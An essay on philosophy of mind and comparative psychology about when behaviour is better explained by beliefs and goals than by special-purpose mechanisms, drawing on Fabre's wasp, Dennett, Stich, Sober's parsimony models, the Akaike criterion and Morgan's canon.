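# When to explain behaviour by knowledge, beliefs and goals rather than by simpler built-in mechanisms

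## Two ways to explain behaviour that looks intelligent

When an animal, a person or a machine does something that looks intelligent, an observer can explain it in two ways. One is that the system acts on its beliefs and goals. The other is that a simpler mechanism produces only that behaviour. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, and philosophers of mind have argued for more than a century over how to choose between the two explanations, with a wasp as their standard example.

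A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with crickets, paralysed by her sting, to feed her young. She drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there while she goes inside for what looks like a sensible last check, then comes out and pulls it in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described moving the cricket a few inches while the wasp was below ground. She came up, fetched the cricket back to the entrance and went down again without it. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and she went down alone every time. If she knew she had just looked inside, she would seem to have no reason to look again. A mechanism in which a cricket at the entrance triggers a visit would produce this loop.

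*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the experiment reached philosophy. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in a popular book on the brain in 1963 and compared the wasp's routine to computer subroutines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Wooldridge's version from 1973 onwards, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Wooldridge had apparently taken the story from *The Science of Life*, a 1931 survey of biology by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. They described Fabre's result and, in the same paragraph, a contrary one from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham, who had repeated the test and found that after a few rounds their wasp dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

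Fabre himself reported wasps that stopped repeating the visit. In a second colony, one wasp gave it up after two or three rounds, seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it in, and her neighbours sooner or later did the same. Fabre treated the colonies that kept repeating the visit as the normal case and never explained why. The later counts that Keijzer collected are just as mixed. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from a related species before it stopped, while Walter Teschner, working with another species in the 1950s, got no more than three or four. In the largest test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of each of 31 wasps up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten dragged the prey in at some point, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons. The visit may also have a use that Fabre missed. Some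 wasps turn round inside the burrow to get into position for pulling, and Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can jam in the nest.

None of this shows that wasps reason. A wasp that stops after four rounds may have drawn a conclusion, or the response may have worn off. Baerends explained the escape from the routine by a switch between acts that belong to the same internal state. But the correction does mean that one stuck routine isn't enough to infer that the whole animal lacks knowledge. Counting repeats at the burrow mouth would also have missed an effect that Baerends found by replacing natural nests with plaster ones, which let him change the number of caterpillars inside. A single inspection governed how much food a wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the day after.

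### The basic terms

A representation is a state of a system that is about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) call this property "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg does not. A belief is a state that represents something as being so and can combine with other beliefs and with goals to guide action. Merely picturing something does not represent it as being so. Someone who has looked down a railway track can shut their eyes and picture the rails meeting in the distance without believing that they meet. A goal is an outcome that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about. An inference is a step from some beliefs to a further belief, or from beliefs and goals to a decision. For a belief to count as knowledge it must at least be true, but the dispute about animals and machines is mostly over whether they have beliefs at all.

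A special-purpose mechanism, whether innate or acquired, produces one kind of response to one kind of input and uses the information it carries for nothing else. One explanation of the behaviour of Fabre's wasp is that she has such a mechanism, and contact with a cricket at the entrance triggers a visit to the burrow, with no goal or belief involved. The other is that she has the goal of a stocked burrow, believes that something might be wrong inside and goes in to find out.

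Even a thermostat can be described in terms of beliefs and goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) describes a thermostat as closing the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65 and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. Each part of this description matches something in the device, but the device's one inner state has no special connection to heat. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that an engineer could connect the same control mechanism to other parts and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

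Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition lets the original state arise from more sources and support more conclusions. It also makes the device harder to transfer to any other job. Dennett finds no point at which a real representation of the world suddenly appears. That seems right, and it means that the definitions above mark the ends of a scale, with the plain thermostat at the special-purpose end.

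### Innate or learned, special-purpose or general

Fabre attributed the wasp's routine to instinct, which means that it is innate rather than learned. Knowing where a capacity came from doesn't settle whether it is special-purpose or general, which depends on what the system can do with information once it has it. People often miss this distinction and treat "instinct" as equivalent to "mere mechanism".

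The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* illustrates the difference with a kingfisher. When the bird dives for a fish, its behaviour conforms to Snell's law, which describes how light bends on passing between air and water. Descartes held that an animal can conform to a general rule without acting on it. An animal that acted on the rule would apply it in an open-ended range of new circumstances, and he saw no sign that animals do. This test does not depend on whether the kingfisher hatched with the right correction for the bending of light or learned it through practice.

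Innate structure may encode knowledge. Suppose a bird hatches with a state that represents the night sky as turning about a point in the north. If the bird uses that state to set a course, to correct it after a storm and to find its way back from somewhere it has never been, the state behaves like a belief, though the bird never learned it. Conversely, a learned habit may not be a belief. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) invents, for another purpose, a factory worker called Otto who must memorise a list of responses to alarms, such as ordering an evacuation if the red light flashes. If Otto drills the list until the red light makes him order the evacuation and he can do nothing else with the fact that it is flashing, not even conclude that his own office is unsafe, he has learned a special-purpose mechanism.

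Learning can also produce a more general ability. In an experiment that the encyclopedia describes, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly down the corridor that matched the colour of the room they had entered by. When smells replaced the colours, these bees chose the corridor with the matching smell. Other bees, which had learned to pick the different colour, picked the different smell. The bees had transferred a relation from one sense to another, though only within the task of choosing a corridor.

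Many capacities may lie somewhere between reflexes and reason, which Descartes called a universal instrument. According to the massive modularity thesis, for example, minds consist of separate mechanisms for separate domains, such as navigation or social life. Such a module could use a piece of information in many ways inside its domain, but not outside it.

### When the two explanations compete

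Every belief has some mechanism that realises it. If a woman walks to the station because she believes her train leaves at noon, nerve cells move her legs, and a complete account of those cells would not show that she lacked the belief. Finding a mechanism therefore does not by itself show whether a system has beliefs. The question is whether describing the system in terms of beliefs and goals captures something that describing its mechanism misses.

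Bennett turns this into a rule, the "unity condition", which allows talk of beliefs and goals only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so adding a desire for food explains nothing more. A different animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Chemistry could explain each episode separately, and more deeply and precisely, but the situations share no single stimulus and the movements share no single pattern. The episodes are united by the fact that the animal can do something in each situation that will bring it food, and its movements tend to bring it. An observer who sees this can predict "It will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing which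 movements to expect.

The rule must allow for mistakes, such as when an animal snaps at a piece of bark the size and shape of a fly. Bennett therefore counts a situation as part of the pattern if, to the animal's senses, it resembles situations in which food is available.

By this standard, the two explanations compete when a description of stimulus and response already covers everything the system does. In that case the special-purpose explanation is the better one, as it is for the thermostat. Dennett also advises against attributing mentality where the facts can be explained without it. This is close to Morgan's canon, the rule that observers should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can account for it. Where stimulus and response leave a pattern unexplained, the existence of an underlying mechanism is not a reason to reject an explanation by beliefs and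 goals.

### What an attribution of belief claims

Suppose that the belief-and-goal description does capture such a pattern. Philosophers still disagree about whether that makes it true.

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. (The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's three levels of explanation are a related scheme.) Dennett holds that any system is a believer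 in the fullest sense of the word if an observer can reliably predict a large amount of its behaviour from the intentional stance.

One objection to this strategy is that it works on everything. A lectern behaves just like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) model an attribution as an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, together with an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more probable in that environment. They prove that every system admits at least one permissible attribution, and most admit many. Some are trivial, because any behaviour is optimal if success is equally likely whatever the system does. So being able to describe a system by beliefs and goals is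 not evidence that it has beliefs. Dennett's answer to the lectern is that the description yields no prediction the observer could not already make. His view would be empty without the requirement that a description yield new predictions.

Dennett also rejects the view that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move in ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They have missed something real if they do not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. *Real Patterns* (1991) develops this idea further. Dennett distinguishes this pattern in behaviour from a matching pattern inside the brain, with a distinct inner state for each belief. He thinks that some version of the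 inner pattern probably exists, but that people can have beliefs without it.

Realists such as Stich think that having beliefs takes more than behaving in ways that talk of beliefs can predict. Stich holds that beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour, and he identifies them by their functional role. If the brain turned out not to be organised that way, on his account there would be no beliefs, even if talk of them predicted behaviour well. His essay from the early 1980s makes two main objections to Dennett.

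The first concerns mistakes. The intentional stance treats a system as ideally rational, and such a system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so the stance cannot account for ordinary error. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, customers suppose that he is not yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett replies, in writings that Stich quotes, that people do learn such generalisations about one another's failings, but use them to correct an initial assumption of ideal rationality. Stich thinks that people never start from that assumption and instead compare others with themselves, which would explain why familiar mistakes are easy to describe and bizarre ones are not.

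Stich's second objection concerns inner states. Dennett had conceded that it would be upsetting to learn that some "people" were puppets controlled remotely by Martians. But the intentional stance would predict the puppets' behaviour as well as ever, so on Dennett's account nothing about their beliefs should change. Stich concludes that the ordinary notion of belief is partly about what goes on inside. Dennett counters with a case in which a Frenchman commits a murder in Trafalgar Square, and the killer, the man who arrests him, a reader of the *Times* and a reader of *Pravda* all come to believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there. Their histories and their relations to the crime differ so much that they seem unlikely to share a single inner state. Stich answers that the four states need only be similar enough for the purpose at hand.

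The puppets seem to show that prediction alone is not sufficient for belief. The Trafalgar Square case counts only against a strict realism that demands identical states. In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests, because Dennett agrees that only a system with a complicated interior could behave richly enough to count as a believer, and realists must get most of their evidence from behaviour. They disagree about systems that behave alike but work differently.

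This affects how much any one test can establish. Pylyshyn's test is whether a system's behaviour changes in a rationally explicable way when its beliefs or goals change. Another test is whether the system reaches the same outcome by a new route when something blocks the old one. Both mainly concern prediction, and for Dennett, passing such tests over a wide enough range is most of what it takes to be a believer. Stich's test, whether a state can take part in almost any inference, concerns the inner states themselves. So does the attempt to tell stored knowledge from a long list of ready-made responses, since the two could produce the same behaviour indefinitely. The search for one hidden state that links many situations to many responses is useful to both sides because it uses behaviour to infer what is inside.

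## Deciding which explanation is simpler: Occam's razor

When either a special-purpose mechanism or a set of beliefs and goals could explain what an animal does, many scientists appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two explanations is preferable when other things are equal. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's razor*, researchers have used the principle to argue both for and against the hypothesis that chimpanzees form beliefs about other minds. They can do so because "simpler" has several meanings.

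### What counts as simpler

Philosophers commonly separate two of these meanings, elegance and parsimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* defines elegance by how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are, and parsimony by how many kinds of entity the theory posits. Work on animal minds adds other meanings, and a set of experiments with chimpanzees shows how the meanings conflict.

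Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for food. In the first experiment, one piece lay in the open and the other behind an opaque barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates tended to go for the piece that the dominant could not see, but showed no preference when the barrier was transparent. They were also more likely to take food if their competitor had not been there when the experimenters hid it, even if another dominant chimpanzee had watched.

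One explanation, which researchers call mind-reading, is that the subordinate forms beliefs about what its rival has seen. The other, behaviour-reading, is that it follows rules about observable facts, such as where the barriers are and who was present. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober turns each explanation into a statistical model with adjustable parameters, which are numbers that researchers estimate from data. His mind-reading model has two parameters, the probability that the subordinate takes the food when it believes the dominant saw it and the probability when it believes the dominant did not. His behaviour-reading model has six, with one pair each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence during hiding.

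| Measure of simplicity | Explanation it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer kinds of process | Behaviour-reading | Both sides accept that chimpanzees respond to observable facts, so beliefs about seeing are an addition |
| Fewer separate rules | Mind-reading | One rule about what the rival has seen covers all the experiments |
| Fewer adjustable parameters | Mind-reading | It needs two, against six |
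| Less demanding computation | Behaviour-reading | The animal need not represent another animal's mental state |
| Fewer evolutionary changes | Mind-reading, on some assumptions | Humans and chimpanzees could have inherited one ability from a common ancestor |

Both of Sober's models attribute some beliefs to the chimpanzee, since even in the second it believes that a barrier is there. But he points out that the same kind of comparison applies between a model with beliefs and a model with none.

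The table leaves out what an explanation has to assume about the animal's past. Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that an explanation by associative learning, in which events or responses become linked through repeated pairing, may need more assumptions about earlier experience than one that credits the animal with a more sophisticated ability. Dogs, for example, behave differently when a person can see them. A sceptic can say that they have learned which human postures precede punishment. Welsh (2010) objects in *Of parrots and parsimony* that this assumes the dog has had enough encounters, in enough different positions, to learn the difference, and that the sceptics present no evidence of such a history.

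Someone who says that one explanation is simpler therefore has to say by which measure, and why that measure is relevant to whether an explanation is true. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) group the many measures into two families: parsimony by components, which means having few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms, and parsimony by constraints, which means being compatible with few patterns of data. A theory can have one kind of parsimony without the other. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. The clearest argument for treating simplicity as evidence concerns parsimony by constraints.

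### Why simplicity might be evidence

That argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the probability of a hypothesis. For comparing two hypotheses the convenient version is the odds form. Let S be a simple hypothesis, C a more flexible one and E the evidence:

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | C)] × [P(S) / P(C)]

The left side is the probability of S divided by the probability of C, given the evidence. The last ratio is the same comparison before the evidence, between the prior probabilities. The middle ratio compares likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observations made, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Simplicity can matter only by affecting one of the two ratios on the right.

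Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, thinks likelihoods offer a more promising reason than priors to favour simpler hypotheses. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. The simpler hypothesis, S, allows only the first two and gives each a probability of 1/2. The more complex hypothesis, C, allows all four and gives each 1/4. If the first outcome occurs, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2, so even prior odds become two to one in favour of S. S gains this advantage because the probabilities a hypothesis gives to the possible outcomes must add up to one, so a hypothesis that allows more outcomes has less probability to give to each. S was also easier to refute, since the third or fourth outcome would have ruled it out. The prior odds still matter. If C had started out three times as probable as S, the same result would leave C ahead by three to two.

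Both sides of the dispute about animals can adjust their explanations to fit results they have already seen. An observer who chooses an animal's beliefs and goals after watching it can make almost any behaviour look rational, since McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some description of this kind. A defender of behaviour rules can likewise accommodate almost any result by adding a new rule after each experiment. Fletcher and Carruthers make this complaint about the chimpanzee research in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*. Either side earns credit for a risky prediction only if it commits to that prediction before the result is known.

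Huemer argues that the simpler form keeps its advantage even if researchers first fix every parameter at its best value. A particular parabola and a particular straight line that both pass close to the data would both have likelihoods close to one, so the advantage would come from the priors instead. A particular line is only one of many possible lines, so it was less probable beforehand than the claim that the relationship is some line or other. Choosing a particular parabola lowers the prior probability more, because it means specifying three numbers rather than two.

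Huemer describes two limits to the likelihood argument. The simpler hypothesis has a higher likelihood only on average over the outcomes it allows, so a more flexible hypothesis can still give more probability to the outcome that occurs. The argument also fails when the hypothesis with fewer entities is at least as flexible as its rival. So the fact that an explanation mentions fewer mental states isn't by itself a reason to believe it.

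Some philosophers have looked for a general reason to give simpler hypotheses higher priors. Huemer describes one argument, which starts from the claim that there is a simplest possible theory but no most complex one. If the levels of complexity go on for ever and their probabilities must add up to one, the probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero. Another argument is that complex theories outnumber simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability even if the world is as likely to be complex as simple. Neither argument helps much in explaining the behaviour of a wasp or a chimpanzee, because neither ranks a particular mechanism above a particular set of beliefs. The first allows the probabilities to rise for a while before they fall, and the second is about averages over whole classes of theories.

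### Trading fit against flexibility

In practice the more flexible model usually fits the data a little better, and researchers need to know whether the improvement is worth having. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to decide in the early 1970s, now known as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. L is its maximum likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its parameters are set to make those data most probable. The natural logarithm, ln, turns this usually tiny probability into a negative number of manageable size, which moves towards zero as the fit improves. Lower scores are better, so 2k penalises flexibility. Sober uses ln L − k, for which higher is better. Multiplying it by −2 gives the AIC.

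The criterion estimates predictive accuracy, meaning how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data from the same source. Only differences between the scores of models fitted to the same data are meaningful. The score is not the probability that the model is true.

Suppose researchers record whether an animal takes food in nine situations with a rival nearby. One model gives each situation its own probability of taking the food, which makes nine parameters. The other uses one probability for all four situations in which the rival cannot see the food and a separate probability for each of the other five, which makes six parameters. The nine-parameter model has a log-likelihood (ln L) of −120 and the six-parameter model has −121.5.

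- Nine parameters: AIC = 2 × 9 − 2 × (−120) = 18 + 240 = 258
- Six parameters: AIC = 2 × 6 − 2 × (−121.5) = 12 + 243 = 255

The nine-parameter model fits better. Its log-likelihood is 1.5 higher, so it makes the data about 4.5 times as probable. The other model still scores better on the criterion, by three points, because three extra parameters would improve the fit even if they corresponded to nothing real. In a large sample, each unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit on average, because it fits chance features of that sample. It lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about the same amount, because the chance features of the new data are different. Three useless parameters would therefore raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 on average, the same as the increase seen here.

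The preference would reverse if the three extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by more than three, one unit for each, making the data more than about twenty times as probable. If the six-parameter model's log-likelihood had been −124, its AIC would have been 260, and the nine-parameter model, with an AIC of 258, would have been preferred. More data could also reverse the preference. If the researchers collected three times as many observations and found the same proportions, both log-likelihoods would triple, to −360 and −364.5, and the AICs would be 738 for nine parameters and 741 for six. The gap in log-likelihood would keep growing with more data if the four situations really differed, but would tend not to grow if it were due to chance.

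Sober's behaviour-reading model of chimpanzees has four more parameters than its rival, so it scores better only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than four. He leaves open which model would score better. New kinds of experiment could add parameters to the behaviour-reading model and so increase the improvement it needs, but this advantage for the rival depends on one inner state linking many situations to the same response. Nobody can observe a chimpanzee's beliefs, so to estimate either model's parameters from behaviour, Sober has to assume that the circumstances of each experiment determine what the animal believes. He sees no way to avoid this assumption. It doesn't undermine the scoring, since researchers can score a model without believing it, but it means that they take for granted the beliefs that a sceptic doubts when they score the models.

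It is also difficult to use the criterion to show that an animal has a particular belief. In the invented example, the six-parameter model specifies only that four situations have the same effect. The animal might believe in all four that its rival cannot see the food, or it might follow a rule about whether there is a clear line between the rival's eyes and the food, with no notion of seeing. Both hypotheses have six parameters and give the same probabilities, so their scores are identical. Sceptics about chimpanzee mind-reading call a general version of this point the logical problem. They argue that an animal could only work out what another sees from observable cues, so a direct response to those cues might explain the same behaviour. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's approach fails to answer the sceptics, which is plainly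 right where two hypotheses give every observation the same probability.

The criterion is also designed to select models that predict well, and Sober stresses that a model everyone knows to be false can sometimes predict better. How much this matters depends on what it means to say that an animal has a belief. For Dennett, it mostly means that attributing beliefs to the animal reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range. A realist such as Stich needs some further reason to think that the parameters of the selected model correspond to states inside the animal.

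Counting parameters can also mislead. Dubova and colleagues describe fitting polynomial curves to data from a cubic (degree three). A curve of degree three predicts new data well and one of degree twenty predicts badly, as the usual warnings about flexibility would suggest, but one of degree one thousand predicts well again. The procedure for fitting such a large model seems to favour smooth curves, a constraint that the parameter count does not reflect. Akaike's criterion doesn't cover such cases because it needs a unique best value for each parameter, and therefore more observations than parameters. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, has a broader doubt about whether the good performance of such criteria on very large samples shows that parsimony is evidence.

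### Where the razor gets its force

Sober holds that parsimony is a reason to prefer an explanation only when some background assumption connects simplicity with plausibility in the problem at hand. Different sciences may rely on assumptions that have nothing in common. Akaike's criterion depends less on the subject, but it also assumes, for example, that new data come from the same source as the old.

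In Welsh's example, someone watches a small, unfamiliar animal move along the ground. The simplest assumption is that it lives on land and gets about on foot. If the observer then recognises it as a bird, the best guess is that it can fly and happens to be on the ground. If it turns out to be a kind of penguin, the best guess is that it swims and cannot fly. The best guess changes with the observer's background knowledge, even though the observation stays the same.

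Whether one cause is a better explanation than two also depends on background assumptions. If the lights in two neighbouring houses go out at the same moment, a power cut is a better explanation than two failed bulbs, because bulbs seldom fail together. But someone who knows that both houses have timers that turn the lights off at eleven o'clock, and that it is eleven, has no reason to prefer the power cut. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, reports that a single cause has a higher likelihood than separate causes under some assumptions and a lower one under others.

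A preference for special-purpose mechanisms over beliefs would need a supporting assumption, such as that these mechanisms are more common among animals. Sober knows of no survey of minds or well-confirmed theory that would justify such an assumption in general, but Fitzpatrick accepts one in particular cases. A fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts, so an explanation that requires this starts at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is much smaller for chimpanzees, because they are closely related to humans, who certainly think about their own thoughts. Morgan's canon favours the lower process in every species, so it needs some other defence.

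### The evolutionary argument

Some of the best background knowledge about animals concerns their ancestry. The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that if two closely related species act alike, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. On this view, attributing a human-like mental life to apes is simpler than assuming a large mental gap between close relatives. One of his examples is from 1996, when a three-year-old boy fell about 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, patted his back and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested a confused maternal instinct, since her keepers had taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal (1997) replies in *Are we in anthropodenial?* that she had her own infant on her back and was unlikely to mistake a blond boy in a red T-shirt for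 a young gorilla.

Biologists use a version of parsimony, called cladistic parsimony, that ranks hypotheses about ancestry by how few evolutionary changes they require. All living birds have wings, so it is more parsimonious to suppose that their common ancestor had wings than that wings evolved many times. Similarly, a single origin of empathy in an ancestor of humans and other apes could explain why both comfort others in distress, while the alternative might need two mechanisms with separate origins. But an explanation that is simpler by this measure can be more complex by another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morgan’s canon* gives the example of crediting chimpanzees with human-like causal learning because they are related to humans, which adds a process to the associative learning they have anyway.

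Sober agrees with de Waal about the number of changes but not about what follows from it. The fact that humans have a trait raises the probability that chimpanzees have it, but not necessarily above one half. If the probability rises from 5 to 30 per cent, kinship is evidence for the trait, but chimpanzees still probably lack it.

The number of evolutionary changes each hypothesis requires depends on what the common ancestor was like. Suppose it already had a simple mechanism for comforting others, which chimpanzees kept, and empathy evolved only in the human line. That also requires a single change, so neither hypothesis is simpler by this count. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, object that species with a common ancestor can still differ in important ways. Some bats navigate by echolocation although their closest living relatives do not, and this difference casts no doubt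 on how closely they are related.

Similar behaviour can also have separate origins. Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, and cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they ate in much the same way, though their lineages split more than 550 million years ago. If both have this kind of memory, it probably evolved twice. The argument from kinship is therefore strongest for apes and hardly applies to Fabre's wasp. Even when humans and apes act alike because they share a mechanism, that mechanism may sometimes be simple. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth points to research that finds simple, unconscious processes behind more human behaviour than people expect.

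### What the razor can settle before a test

Even without new observations, an observer can use the razor to avoid accepting an addition that isn't needed to explain the existing ones. Whatever the evidence, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. An observer with evidence for A and none for B should therefore neither accept nor reject B. Sober calls this the razor of silence. He contrasts it with a razor of denial, by which the observer would conclude that B is false. The rules of probability do not support that conclusion. For example, a basket is at least as likely to hold one or more apples as two or more, but that does not make it more likely to hold exactly one than exactly two.

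If contact with a cricket at the entrance is enough to explain every visit the wasp makes to the burrow, then under the razor of silence the visits are no reason to credit her with a belief about what is inside. She may still have such a belief, and we would need separate evidence to conclude that special-purpose mechanisms alone produce her behaviour.

Before the data arrive, researchers can also write both explanations as models, count the parameters and work out how much better the more flexible one must fit to be preferred. This penalises flexibility in either explanation, including one in which an observer keeps adjusting an animal's beliefs to suit its behaviour. Researchers cannot use the razor to determine which explanation will fit well enough to justify its flexibility, or to choose between explanations that predict the same things. To settle those questions, they need an experiment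 in which the two explanations give different probabilities to what the animal will do.

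## Deciding which explanation to assume first: Lloyd Morgan's canon

An experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations may take years to arrange, and until then observers need a way to decide which to assume. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that soon became known as Morgan's canon. He wrote that an observer may never attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" could account for it.

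Some readers thought this barred them from ever crediting animals with higher processes, so Morgan added a qualification, first in a book of 1900 and then in the 1903 edition of the *Introduction*. He explained that the canon does not rule out a higher process if there is already "independent evidence" that the animal has it. He also proposed the word "processes" in place of "faculty", since "faculty" might suggest a mind divided into separate powers.

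The rider allows evidence to carry over from one task to another. This matters because a lower explanation of any single action is nearly always available, so if observers had to judge each action by itself, hardly any would count as evidence of something higher. If a chimpanzee has passed a well-controlled test of planning, observers may credit it with planning when it later does something ambiguous. The first piece of evidence must still be behaviour that no lower process can "fairly" explain, as Morgan put it in 1903, and he did not specify how far a lower explanation can be stretched before it stops being fair.

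### How Tony learned to open the gate

Morgan's best-known example is his fox terrier, Tony, who let himself out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the front gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched Tony learn this by trial and error, but a passer-by who saw only the result might well have supposed that the dog understood what a latch does.

The gate had upright iron bars five or six inches apart, and so did the low walls on either side. At first Tony ran up and down the wall, putting his head out through one gap after another to look at the road. After three or four minutes he happened to put his head through the gap beneath the latch and lifted it. He pulled back and had started looking out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted through. From then on Morgan waited at the gate until Tony lifted the latch himself.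 The dog tried the wrong gaps less and less often, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right one.

Someone who saw only the finished trick wouldn't know that it began with an accident and improved slowly. A dog that had worked out what the latch does would look the same on the last day, but would probably have gone straight back to the latch on the second day. Tony's slow learning makes associative learning more probable, because that process predicts a gradual decline in errors. It doesn't prove that he understood nothing, since people also learn by trial and error things they later come to understand.

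Another of Morgan's observations is better evidence, because he changed the task after Tony had learned it. He threw a ball into a corner so that it bounced off the left-hand wall, and within four days Tony was taking a short cut to meet it. On the fifth day Morgan bounced it off the right-hand wall. Tony raced left as before and searched for eleven minutes without finding it. Once he had learned the short cut to the right, he failed in the same way when the ball went left again. He never learned to judge from the direction of the throw which way the ball would bounce.

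Explanations by associative learning often have to assume a history of experience, but Morgan had recorded it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, argue that the canon makes sense only as part of Morgan's programme of studying how behaviour develops. In 1886 Morgan complained about a report of an orang-utan that untied three knots in a rope to make the rope long enough to reach a key. The witness wrote that the ape recognised what stood in the way of its desires, which was an inference, not an observation. Morgan then doubted that a science of animal minds was possible, but by 1894 he thought experiments on learning could supply the evidence that such anecdotes lacked.

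The lower process Morgan had in mind was richer than a special-purpose mechanism. He discusses a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it in a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit as it arrived. The writer who reported this thought the dog had concluded that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought the sight of the rabbit had simply reminded the dog of the drain. The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse objected that a dog does not want to catch a drain, so it must have expected the rabbit to be there shortly. Morgan replied that he had meant just this kind of expectation.

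If an animal represents the rabbit as about to reach the drain, and this representation combines with the goal of catching the rabbit, the animal has something at least close to a belief. Morgan was deciding whether animals expect things on the basis of experience or reason with general concepts. Using his canon to choose between explaining behaviour by beliefs and explaining it by a mechanism without beliefs extends the canon beyond that question.

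The American psychologist Edward Thorndike was already making the lower explanation even simpler. He shut hungry cats in small wooden cages that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The cats clawed about until they happened to do the right thing, and over many trials they stopped making the useless movements. In some cages Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself, and the cats learned to do that too, though their licks became very slight. Licking has no visible connection with a door, so these cats cannot have learned it by seeing how the door worked. Thorndike concluded that the sight of the cage had become linked directly to an impulse to act, with no need for an idea of the result.

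### Morgan's argument from evolution

In a 2019 encyclopedia entry, Thomas reports that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks described the canon as a rule of parsimony, or Occam's razor applied to animals, and that only three gave a generally accurate account. Morgan had already rejected this reading on the page after he stated the canon. He granted that it often seems simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to trace its behaviour to a long history of experience. But he pointed out that creation by God is also a simpler explanation of living things than evolution, and that a sudden crack in the earth is a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion by a river. Besides, the explanation by reasoning is simple only if one ignores the complicated mind it requires.

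Morgan's own argument starts from evolution. Humans know only their own minds at first hand, so they have to judge other animals' minds by comparison, and Morgan distinguishes three ways of doing this. Under the "method of levels", a dog has some human faculties more or less in full but lacks the highest ones. Under "uniform reduction", it has all of them in weaker form. Under the "method of variation", each faculty can be stronger or weaker than in humans, or missing. Morgan thought variation the most probable because natural selection develops whatever helps an animal in its own way of life. Higher faculties can also evolve from lower ones, so an animal's lineage may not yet have developed them. He concluded that observers must not assume that an animal has a higher faculty without good reason.

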